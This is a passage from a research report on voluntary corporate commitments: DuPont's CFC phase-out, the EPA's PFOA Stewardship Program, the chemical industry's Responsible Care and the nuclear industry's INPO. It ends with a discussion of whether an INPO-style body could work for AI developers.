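Companies could not sell a CFC substitute until someone had shown that it was safe to breathe and harmless in the atmosphere. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up two joint programs, one to test alternatives for toxicity and the other to study their effects on the environment. Sharing the work kept the companies from repeating one another's experiments and gave regulators in different countries the same evidence.

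The tests were a hurdle. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, Steed described a promising solvent that proved highly toxic to laboratory animals before a two-year study had finished. The companies shared only what gave none of them a competitive advantage, and competed hard on manufacturing. According to Falkner, DuPont spent more on alternatives than any other producer, over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. DuPont said it would begin commercial production of a new refrigerant, HFC-134a, by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of ICI.

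Makers of foam food packaging moved much faster. In April 1988, 15 companies that made egg cartons and fast-food containers agreed to stop using the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year. Campaigners and schoolchildren had been confronting McDonald's over its foam boxes, and McDonald's and other chains had told their suppliers they would stop buying from them unless they dropped the CFCs. The 15 companies accounted for only about 2 percent of American CFC use, but they were the first whole group of users to agree to a deadline.

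The EPA brought the companies together with three environmental groups. The companies agreed to the deadline, to share CFC-free technology abroad and to switch to foam blown with hydrocarbons as soon as they safely could. The environmental groups agreed to end their campaign against foam packaging and to tell the press about the benefits of the change. The EPA got food regulators to quickly approve a stopgap, HCFC-22, which cut the product's ozone-depleting potential by 95 percent. HCFC-22 was already on the market, cost only slightly more than the old chemical and made containers that looked nearly identical. DuPont's announcement three weeks earlier had none of these advantages, since refrigeration had no tested substitute and the company could not name a year.

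### A faster schedule

In January 1990, DuPont still warned against moving too fast, telling a House committee that ending CFC production by July 1, 1996, would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about proposed laws. A trade group for air conditioning and refrigeration told the committee to expect shutdowns in supermarkets, offices, hotels and hospitals, according to the project's *Industry groups Quotes*.

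Governments tightened the schedule anyway. In June 1990 the treaty's members agreed in London to end production entirely by 2000. In 1991 DuPont executives, citing new measurements over the Arctic, encouraged the EPA to go faster. President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline to the end of 1995, six months earlier than the date DuPont had called disruptive. In 1992 the treaty's members agreed in Copenhagen to end most CFC production by 1996.

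The warning was exaggerated but had some basis. American carmakers didn't plan to introduce air conditioners that used HFC-134a until 1994, and 140 million cars already on the road needed CFCs for servicing. DuPont meant to stop producing CFCs in 1994, but the US government, worried about angry drivers, asked it to continue for another year. In 1994, the German producer Hoechst became the first chemical company to stop.

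DuPont's promise counts as durable because an equivalent law soon replaced it. The purely voluntary period lasted about 27 months, from March 1988 to June 1990, which is too short to show what the company would have done if the treaty had still required only a 50 percent cut.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it based the decision on the science. Glas wrote in the abstract of *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had evolved with the best available information. Another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect in the week they made it. The timing of the decision and the content of the panel's report support this account, since ozone loss that models had predicted for the future was already happening over American and European cities. DuPont's own analysis found that even under the Montreal Protocol, the rate of ozone destruction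 would more than double over the next century.

But other companies could read the same report. Falkner points out that it did not prove beyond dispute that CFCs had caused the ozone loss, and it did not recommend a policy. DuPont could have defended the treaty as a sensible compromise, as most CFC users continued to do. DuPont also had unusually good access to the evidence before March 1988. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica had tied chlorine to the ozone hole the previous autumn, and McFarland was the Ozone Trends Panel's only member from industry. He may have had to keep the panel's findings confidential, but Heckert's letter of March 4 suggests that DuPont was not eager to find its condition met.

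Fear of American law explains DuPont's 1986 decision better. Steed and the head of the industry alliance believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted, and EPA officials were calling for an immediate cut of 85 percent. DuPont had already seen how a ban in one country could hurt its position abroad, and an international cap would also bind ICI and the French producer Atochem. The threat remained in 1988, when Congress was considering bills that went beyond the treaty, and DuPont officials recognized that the panel's findings would speed up the timetable. One vice-president argued that if DuPont didn't announce a phase-out, another producer would do it first and take the credit.

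One explanation is that DuPont expected to make more money from the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe favor this explanation, alongside political pressure. CFCs had become a bulk commodity with thin profits, while the replacements were hard to make, and only a few large companies had the engineering skill and the hundreds of millions of dollars required. DuPont expected to sell them at 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs. An EPA team estimated that they would cost 3 to 5 times as much as CFCs to produce. Since refrigerants are a small part of the price of a refrigerator, buyers could afford the increase, but nobody would pay it until governments removed the cheaper CFCs from the market. Glas said "there is tremendous market potential" in the CFC sales that regulation was about to eliminate.

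Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, turned this idea into a model with DuPont as a leading example. Two identical firms share a market, and each can pay a fixed sum to make its production clean. The government then sets an emissions tax, which the firms lobby to influence. In the simplest version, buyers want a fixed quantity of 1, and producing *x* costs a firm *x*²/4. If only one firm goes clean, a tax of *t* per unit gives it a share of ½ + *t* and leaves its rival with ½ − *t*. Before the tax, the price is 0.25 and each firm earns 0.0625. A tax of 0.1 raises the clean firm's share to 60 percent and its profit to 0.09, while the rival's profit falls to 0.04. The clean firm gains 0.0275, so it will go clean and lobby for the tax if the new technology costs less than that. Without the prospect of the tax, it would have no reason to invest.

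The model explains why a polluter might want a strong law, but it fits the history only loosely. Grey dates DuPont's turn to March 1988 and places it before the Montreal Protocol, but DuPont had backed a global cap in 1986, and the treaty was signed in 1987. The order of investment also differs from the model. DuPont did useful research in the 1970s, but it began its heaviest spending on substitutes after governments had started to create a market for them.

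Expired patents probably did not motivate DuPont's phase-out, though they are often cited as part of the profit explanation. The original CFC patents expired in the 1940s, so their loss cannot explain a decision made forty years later. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment program, said that producers supported the treaty because CFCs had lost their patent protection, according to the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*. DuPont's officials denied that this influenced them.

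DuPont profited less than it had hoped. Grey finds that a clean firm gains less when buyers can easily go elsewhere, and many of DuPont's customers did. Electronics companies had insisted that they could not do without the solvent CFC-113, but they learned to clean circuit boards with water or make boards that needed no cleaning. According to Falkner, world use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European spray makers switched to hydrocarbons after Johnson Wax and others began to advertise "ozone friendly" cans there too. Congress also put a windfall tax on the remaining CFCs. Falkner concludes that the producers never found an outcome in which everyone won, and that regulation was a second-best result for companies that had fought it for over ten years.

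Falkner attributes the companies' influence to what he calls technological power. Officials had no research programs of their own to find substitutes, so the deadlines they considered feasible depended on what producers and users were willing to develop. This explains why a promise from a company with 2 percent of its revenue at stake could change a treaty. Once the leading producer had accepted a full phase-out, its competitors found it harder to argue that one was impossible.

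Fear of a law that applied only to Americans probably led DuPont to act in 1986, and the panel's report determined when it acted again in 1988. The prospect of selling substitutes made both decisions affordable, and helps explain why DuPont led while producers that had done less research held back. None of these three factors seems sufficient alone. DuPont had known since the 1970s that it might sell substitutes, for example, but it shelved them as soon as the threat of a law receded.

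### Substitutes with problems of their own

The commercial interest that helped end CFCs also slowed the removal of their replacements. Producers wanted chemicals as similar as possible to CFCs so that customers could keep most of their equipment, and they settled on two families. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere, but some of its chlorine still gets there. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

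The problems with the CFC substitutes were hardly a surprise, though the term "regrettable substitution" usually suggests one. By 1988 scientists were warning that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, and people had already raised the warming effect of HFCs. Falkner writes that industry and government officials largely ignored these concerns because they wanted replacements on the market quickly. The substitutes still left the public better off than before. According to Andersen and colleagues, a kilogram of HCFC-22 warms the climate about 1,750 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, compared with 10,200 times for the CFC-12 it replaced. The substitution was regrettable because the stopgap lasted so long once companies had invested in it.

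DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them in 1990, the company told Congress that other technologies were not ready and that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment in substitutes, so customers would keep using CFCs and release more chlorine. This was a serious argument because the worst chemicals were still on sale. Congress nevertheless provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22. The treaty's members moved more slowly, setting only a non-binding goal in 1990 of ending HCFC use by 2040. In 1995 they settled on 2020 for rich countries, with another ten years for servicing old equipment.

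Some manufacturers skipped the stopgap chemicals. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. The big German manufacturers first campaigned against the design and then adopted it, and by 1996 it had 90 percent of the country's household market. It did not spread in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept it out and manufacturers had already committed to HFC-134a.

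Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue that regulation is most stable when the regulated companies benefit from it. The ozone case supports this, but it also shows that companies will defend a rule that protects the wrong product. Climate policy eventually created pressure to stop using HCFCs. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2007, one speaker estimated that ending HCFCs sooner could avoid the equivalent of a billion tons of carbon dioxide for as little as 50 cents a ton. The treaty's members brought the HCFC deadlines forward that year, and in 2016 they agreed to phase down HFCs too. By then, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals depended on HFCs and similar compounds. Other users had changed their technology, contained the gases or given up the product.

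## PFOA: eight companies and an agreed end date

Perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA, is a chain of eight carbon atoms bound mostly to fluorine. DuPont and other companies used it to make fluoropolymers, the plastics in some Teflon pans and in waterproof, breathable clothing. Related chemicals called telomers, which helped carpets, textiles and paper repel stains and grease, could also break down into PFOA.

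PFOA is one of the PFAS, a large family of chemicals often called "forever chemicals" because they last for decades in the environment. The EPA's *Long-Chain Perfluoroalkyl Carboxylate and Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonate Chemical Substances; Significant New Use Rule* (2020) puts its half-life in the human body at 2.3 to 3.8 years. Studies of exposed people have associated it with high cholesterol, thyroid disorders, and testicular and kidney cancer. An international cancer research group now classifies it as carcinogenic to humans, according to The New Lede's *EPA walks back PFAS drinking water protections*, but the evidence was much weaker when companies agreed to give it up.

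### 3M leaves first

On May 16, 2000, the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, a close relative of PFOA, by about the end of the year. PFOS was used in Scotchgard stain repellents, firefighting foam and floor polish, and 3M was the only American company that made it. The affected products brought in about 2 percent of the company's nearly $16 billion in annual sales, according to 3M (2000). CFCs had accounted for the same share of DuPont's revenue.

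3M's own research had prompted the concern. Charles Auer, an EPA official, summarized it for foreign regulators the same day. PFOS had turned up in blood-bank samples and in fish-eating birds, and in one rat study the higher doses killed all the first-generation offspring. 3M questioned whether the rat deaths were relevant to people, but it decided to leave the market anyway and also committed to ending production of PFOA.

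The EPA praised 3M for coming forward voluntarily, but said in the same press statement that the decision followed negotiations. In *Phaseout of PFOS*, Auer (2000) wrote that regulation "would have been difficult and time consuming at best". 3M therefore acted under a fairly weak threat of a ban. It had little revenue at stake, and its own data had convinced the EPA that the technology was unacceptable.

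### The case against DuPont

Other companies, including DuPont, continued to use PFOA. American law requires companies to tell the EPA immediately if they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2004 the EPA filed two complaints alleging that DuPont had withheld such information, some of it since 1981. The penalty could be $25,000 or more for each day of delay.

DuPont settled in December 2005 for $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The company also agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, mostly to find out whether nine of its telomer products could break down into PFOA. The case concerned DuPont's failure to report information about PFOA, and the settlement did not require it to stop using the chemical.

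### The program of 2006

In January 2006, the month after the settlement, EPA administrator Stephen Johnson invited eight companies to join the PFOA Stewardship Program. They were Arkema, Asahi, Ciba (which BASF later bought), Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, Solvay Solexis, and 3M with its subsidiary Dyneon. All eight accepted by the March 1 deadline.

According to the EPA's *2010/15 PFOA Stewardship Program*, which reproduces Johnson's letter to DuPont, each company committed to cut its PFOA emissions and the amount of PFOA in its products to 95 percent below 2000 levels by 2010, and to work toward eliminating both by 2015. The commitments covered the company's operations worldwide. They also covered precursors, which can break down into PFOA, and similar chemicals with longer carbon chains, so a company could not comply by switching to one of those.

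The companies had to submit baseline figures by October 31, 2006, and publish a progress report every October after that. They gave the EPA more detailed figures in confidence and agreed to help develop reliable laboratory methods for measuring the chemicals. To help monitor the results, the EPA began work on adding PFOA to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial emissions (EPA, 2006).

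Johnson admitted in the letter that the EPA knew of no study linking current exposure levels to human health effects. He presented the program as a way to act before exposure reached a harmful level. He also conceded that cost and technology might make it impossible to eliminate PFOA completely by 2015, which is probably why the second commitment was only to "working toward" that goal.

### Results by company

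The EPA's *PFOA Stewardship Program Baseline Year Summary Report* shows that the companies' baseline years range from 1999 to 2005, because those without figures for 2000 used the nearest year they had. The table gives each company's U.S. emissions and its cumulative cuts.

| Company | Baseline emissions (kg a year) | Cut by end of 2006 | Cut by end of 2010 | Final report, end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
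| DuPont | 49,400 | 98% | 99% | "Met the program goals" in 2014 |
| Arkema | 10,000–100,000 | 22% | 83% | "Met the program goals" |
| Asahi | 5,230 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Solvay Solexis | 2,000–20,000 | 28% | 97% | 100% |
| 3M/Dyneon | 1,700 | 100% | 100% | "Met the program goals" in 2008 |
| Daikin | Confidential | 94% | Over 95% | 100% |
| Ciba/BASF | 30, including products | Over 99% | 100% | "Met the program goals" in 2012 |
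| Clariant | No relevant US operations | – | – | "Met the program goals" in 2013 |

Two of the 2006 figures are not quite comparable with the rest. Solvay's covers only the longer-chain chemicals, and Daikin's measures emissions per kilogram of fluoropolymer produced.

Four of the eight companies (Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay) met the 2010 goal in full, according to ISHN's *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*. The company figures in EPA (2016) show where the other four fell short. Arkema was still releasing more than a tonne a year in the United States. Asahi had completed its US reductions but had cut its precursor emissions abroad by only 72 percent. BASF's precursor emissions abroad had risen to about 1.9 times the baseline. Clariant also missed the target abroad, although it had started with less than 10 kilograms of PFOA emissions a year.

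By the end of 2015 all eight companies reported success, but five of them gave no figures in the final tables (EPA, 2017). The missing figures matter most for Arkema, whose last published US results, to the end of 2013, showed a 91 percent cut, with between 500 and 2,000 kilograms still escaping each year (EPA, 2016). It kept its percentage cuts abroad confidential. Because the 2015 goal was to work toward elimination, a company could say it had met the goal without reaching zero. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the program attributes the claim of success to the companies, which "state that they met" the goals.

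Human blood tests provide a check independent of company reports. The average American's blood level of PFOA fell by 25 percent between 1999–2000 and 2003–2004, according to an EPA statement in Reliable Plant's *EPA*. The program had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused the drop, and 3M's withdrawal is a likelier cause. Given PFOA's half-life, the level would have fallen by about 50 to 70 percent over four years if all exposure had stopped, so most people were evidently still taking in a good deal of it.

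### Whether the law closed off a return

When the program ended, no American rule prevented companies from making or using PFOA again. The EPA acknowledged that, without a regulation, companies could start making it at any time without notice. The agency had proposed a rule in January 2015 but did not complete it until July 2020, after Congress set a deadline. The proposal probably discouraged companies from going back to PFOA in the meantime, because anyone who started a new use after it appeared would have to stop when the final rule took effect.

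Under the 2020 rule, a company that wants to resume an abandoned use must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance and wait until the agency has reviewed the risk. The EPA can then prohibit, restrict or allow the use. The rule is therefore a little weaker than the companies' promise, but it also applies to companies that never joined the program.

The rule also left gaps. The EPA cannot use this power against ongoing uses, so it exempted several. The rule covers imported goods with PFOA in a surface coating, such as clothing, furniture and electronic parts, but not imported goods that contain fluoropolymers. In 2015 the EPA believed companies were still importing fluoropolymers made with PFOA. It later heard that the use of one type had ended, but it had not proposed to cover those goods. Importers do not have to test their goods, though the EPA put the average cost of a test at $150 per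 article.

The gap for existing uses mattered when the EPA investigated Inhance Technologies, a Texas company that had never joined the program. Inhance treats plastic containers with fluorine to keep their contents from leaking through the walls. The EPA found PFAS in an insecticide stored in one of these containers and traced them to the treatment. In December 2023 it ordered Inhance to stop making these chemicals, and Inhance sued, saying the orders would bankrupt it.

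The Fifth Circuit ruled for the company in *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024). It held that a process Inhance had used since 1983 could not be a "new use", even if the EPA had only just discovered it. The judges added that the EPA could still regulate Inhance under another section of the same law, which requires the agency to weigh costs against benefits. Environmental groups petitioned for a rule under that section covering PFOA and two related chemicals, and the EPA agreed in July 2024 to begin a proceeding. Two of the groups sued to force a ban, but a court dismissed the case, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Dismisses Suit Seeking TSCA Section 6 Rule Prohibiting Production*.

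The phase-out has lasted at the eight companies. The EPA's fact sheet, updated in September 2026, still describes their American production and imports of PFOA as phased out, more than ten years after the deadline. It also warns that companies outside the program may be making, importing or using the chemical.

### GenX and the other replacements

By the time of the 2010 results, companies had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals, according to an EPA statement reprinted by ISHN. To make fluoropolymers, DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a technology based on the six-carbon chemical HFPO-DA. The program's targets covered PFOA, its precursors and related longer-chain chemicals, so a company could switch to a shorter-chain chemical and still report a 100 percent cut.

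GenX, the replacement for PFOA, turned out to be a problem too. In April 2024 the EPA limited it in drinking water to 10 parts per trillion, compared with 4 for PFOA (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). Because the EPA decided that the replacement needed its own limit, this is a case of regrettable substitution. The limits also depend on what water utilities can measure and remove, and scientists have studied PFOA much more than GenX, so it is uncertain how much safer GenX is, if at all.

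In May 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind the GenX limit and to give water systems two more years, until 2031, to meet the PFOA limit. Some coverage, including LaMotte (2026), *Key landmark regulations against 'forever' toxins removed by Trump administration*, treated the GenX limit as already gone, but Jones found that neither proposal was final as of November 21. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, gave as the reason that the previous administration had skipped steps the law requires, and the agency has said that a new review could lead to stricter limits. Ken Cook of the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns on chemicals, accused the agency of giving in to chemical lobbyists and water utilities.

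American law requires companies to notify the EPA before manufacturing a new chemical, which gave the agency a chance to examine these substitutes. That review evidently did not keep GenX out of the water supply. Companies would have had more reason to look for safer replacements if the program had measured success by the total hazard of what they released instead of by a list of chemicals.

### Which features of the program mattered

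The program had few members, a common baseline, fixed dates, and annual reports to an agency with legal powers. The company figures give some evidence about the baseline and dates, but very little about the other features.

The 2000 baseline made the target much easier for DuPont, the largest known emitter. Its American emissions had already fallen from 49,400 kilograms in 2000 to 1,100 by the end of 2006, according to EPA (2015), and the company had reported cuts when it submitted its baseline that October. In 2010 it released 319 kilograms, 99 percent less than in 2000 but only 71 percent less than in 2006. DuPont would have missed the target if the program had counted from 2006, its first year. But a 2006 baseline would have penalized the companies that had acted early and given others a reason to wait the next time.

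The dates seem to have mattered most to companies that had done little before 2006. Asahi's American emissions were still 5,027 kilograms in 2007 but fell to zero by 2009. Solvay released 1.28 grams per kilogram of product in 2009 and 0.035 grams in 2010, a fall of 97 percent in the last year before the deadline. Solvay probably would not have cut so much that year without a deadline. A substitute might have become ready then, but companies often schedule that work to meet a date too. Arkema missed the deadline but kept cutting afterwards.

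The effect of having few members is harder to judge. All eight invited companies joined, compared with about one in eight for the 33/50 program, but the two programs differed in too many other ways to credit the number of members. The EPA chose the eight because they dominated the industry, and it had already worked with some of them on testing for several years. Inviting only the major producers meant the program missed companies like Inhance, which did not know it was making PFAS.

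The figures also don't separate the effect of the annual reports from that of the EPA's legal powers, since all eight companies reported to the same agency under the same law. The reports did reveal Arkema's shortfall and the rise in BASF's precursors while there was still time to correct them. DuPont, the company with the record fine, had made most of its cuts by 2006, which fits the earlier finding that firms with recent enforcement actions were more likely to join the 33/50 program. But 3M had cut its American emissions to zero by then, and it began withdrawing four years before the EPA filed its first complaint against DuPont.

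## Responsible Care and INPO: two industries that policed themselves

In the PFOA program, a government agency set the targets and collected the reports. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each did this themselves, through Responsible Care and INPO, after an accident at one company damaged the reputation of the rest. Both programs asked companies to do more than the law required, though neither was a phase-out. The two industries dealt very differently with members that fell short.

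### The codes of Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls also showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little to improve its standing on its own.

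The association made the program a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes on subjects such as pollution, process safety, chemical transport and relations with neighbors. The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production line or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

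Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check the report. At first, only the consultant hired to add up the results knew how any single company was doing, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. The association relied on embarrassment and good examples at its many meetings, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel members but had not done so, and antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another.

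### Members against non-members

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care's gentle approach worked. They used the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They counted a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

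The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they also polluted more for their size and line of business. Once in the program, they improved more slowly than non-members in a model that compared firms with one another. In a second model, which compared each firm with its own record, the difference was too uncertain to tell from zero, but that model relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm.

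The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But King and Lenox's estimates imply that non-members reduced emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, and members only about 2 points faster. One possible reason is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the companies outside the program. King and Lenox also suggest that membership helped heavy polluters hide. If outsiders can't tell members apart, the worst companies have the most to gain from joining. Economists call this adverse selection, and it worsens the free-riding that any industry promise invites.

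There are other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. The models also explained little of the variation in improvement, because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment.

The codes covered more than emissions. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members, all of which had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals. Inside the plants, some companies did little more than document their existing practices, while a few managers called the program a "whole new way of thinking". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which looked for models of self-policing after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, cited research crediting the program's success to pressure among executives, but King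 and Lenox found no such success on toxic emissions.

### Later audits, and a stricter code for distributors

The association tightened the program in stages. In 1994 it offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began reporting lagging companies by name to a board committee. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 it decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and send the ranking to all of them.

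By July 2000 about half the members had gone through the optional review. According to Nash, reviewers checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and could keep it private.

Responsible Care's requirements became stronger after King and Lenox published their results. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that the association had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program "with third-party verification". The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described mandatory compliance and auditing as remarkable for a program that may have started as a way to head off regulation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King gives his own research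 some of the credit for the change, citing a federal government report. The mandatory audits began after the period he and Lenox studied, so their results can't show whether the tighter program cut emissions faster.

Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and resell to smaller users, went further. Their association started its own code in 1991 and later required every member to accept an on-site audit by an outside firm. It ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 for refusing an earlier check, and of nine more for refusing the audit, but would not name them. Nash attributes the difference to pressure from manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to inspect the companies that handled their products, so distributors faced many separate inspections and preferred a single credible one. Manufacturers could also stop dealing with a distributor that fell short,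 the same kind of leverage McDonald's had used over the makers of its foam boxes. Nash cautioned, however, that nobody had yet measured whether the distributors' stricter code reduced pollution.

### How INPO inspects and grades reactors

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter federal rules. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives.

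The oil spill commission described INPO's methods in 2011. A team of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked for other utilities and joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. It watched how people worked, including how operators handled emergencies in a simulator, and avoided checklists because INPO did not want plants to aim just at ticking boxes. INPO could attract people with the necessary skills because it matched industry salaries, which a government agency often cannot do.

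INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had earned a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40 percent of sites earned a 1, and INPO congratulated them at a dinner for everyone at the conference. One former executive compared earning a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

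The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged less for sites with top grades. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. No utility had left INPO by 2011. One that did would have had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and might have lost its coverage.

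INPO kept its grades from the public, but it met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and reported serious problems at particular plants. Beginning in December 1984, INPO's inspectors found safety problems throughout the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. Its concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The case gave INPO a reputation for power, but the change in management had taken more than three years and a federal order.

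Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the change in the nuclear industry, presents it as a surprising success of "communitarian" regulation. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the title refers to nuclear executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm them all. King and Lenox report that, besides this shared fear, Rees thought INPO had other advantages over Responsible Care: fewer companies, government regulation that reduced competition between them, and the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

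Self-policing has failed where no strong regulator stood behind it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary program that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the program four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities promised to manage coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulation. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The oil spill commission used both cases to argue that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it.

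### The safety record and who deserves credit

American reactors have become much safer since INPO's early years. By 2011, according to the oil spill commission, the industry had cut its radiation accident rate to a sixth of the 1980s level and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. NRC staff calculated in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the yearly number of accident precursors (equipment failures or disruptions that could lead to an accident) had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half the rate of 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise.

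It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the NRC changed its own rules after the accident, while the industry was reforming itself. Insurers and workplace safety officials also inspected the plants. The NRC's staff reported that serious inspection findings had been about 70 percent rarer since 2015 than in the previous 15 years, but attributed much of the drop to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. Experience probably helped too. Only four reactors have started up or restarted since 2000, so utilities have had decades to learn to run most of the others.

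King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with non-members, but INPO has no such comparison group because every utility that runs a reactor belongs to it. The next best test would be whether plants with good INPO grades later had fewer accidents than plants with bad ones, but outsiders cannot run it because INPO keeps the grades secret. The secrecy may also be part of why the system works, since executives are probably more candid when a bad grade will not reach the newspapers.

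On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted for a smaller inspection program which, together with related changes, reduces its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Congress and the president had both told the agency to streamline its oversight. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the cut would reflect "the high levels of industry safety performance", as quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). At least two NRC inspectors will still work at every site, so the threat of federal enforcement remains. The cut is nevertheless a new test for INPO, whose standards have so far held under closer federal inspection. If the plants' record stays good for several years, the case for crediting INPO will be stronger.

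### Whether AI developers are enough like utilities

The main objection to copying INPO for AI is that nuclear utilities had little reason to undercut one another, because a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful rival. According to the Institute for Law & AI, AI developers are in a winner-take-most race that creates intense pressure to put capabilities ahead of safety. They also may not share a single reputation. Customers choose between named products, so one developer's failure could bring its rivals business as easily as discredit them.

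Oil companies raised a similar objection when the oil spill commission suggested that they create their own INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that their industry was more fragmented than nuclear power, that cooperation between executives raised antitrust concerns, and that companies would worry about exposing trade secrets. AI developers share the antitrust and trade secret problems but not the fragmentation, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

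Antitrust law, at least, could change. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that American policy could let developers test models jointly, share safety information and pool resources while keeping the core of competition law.

Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard but cooperate on safety, because they know that passengers who distrust one airline may stop flying altogether. In the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 there were four or five a year, though airlines were flying at least ten times as much. The comparison with AI is limited because the capabilities that AI developers compete to sell are also the source of the risk, while airlines don't attract passengers by flying more dangerous planes.

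Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that critics often dismiss the comparison because the two fields differ so much. Hatz argues that these differences can also be instructive, if they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI and why. For INPO, the most important differences are competition among AI companies and the lack of a comparable regulator. An AI version of INPO would need a way to keep careless rivals from gaining an advantage, and someone with the power to stop a member that ignored it.

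### A self-regulatory body for AI
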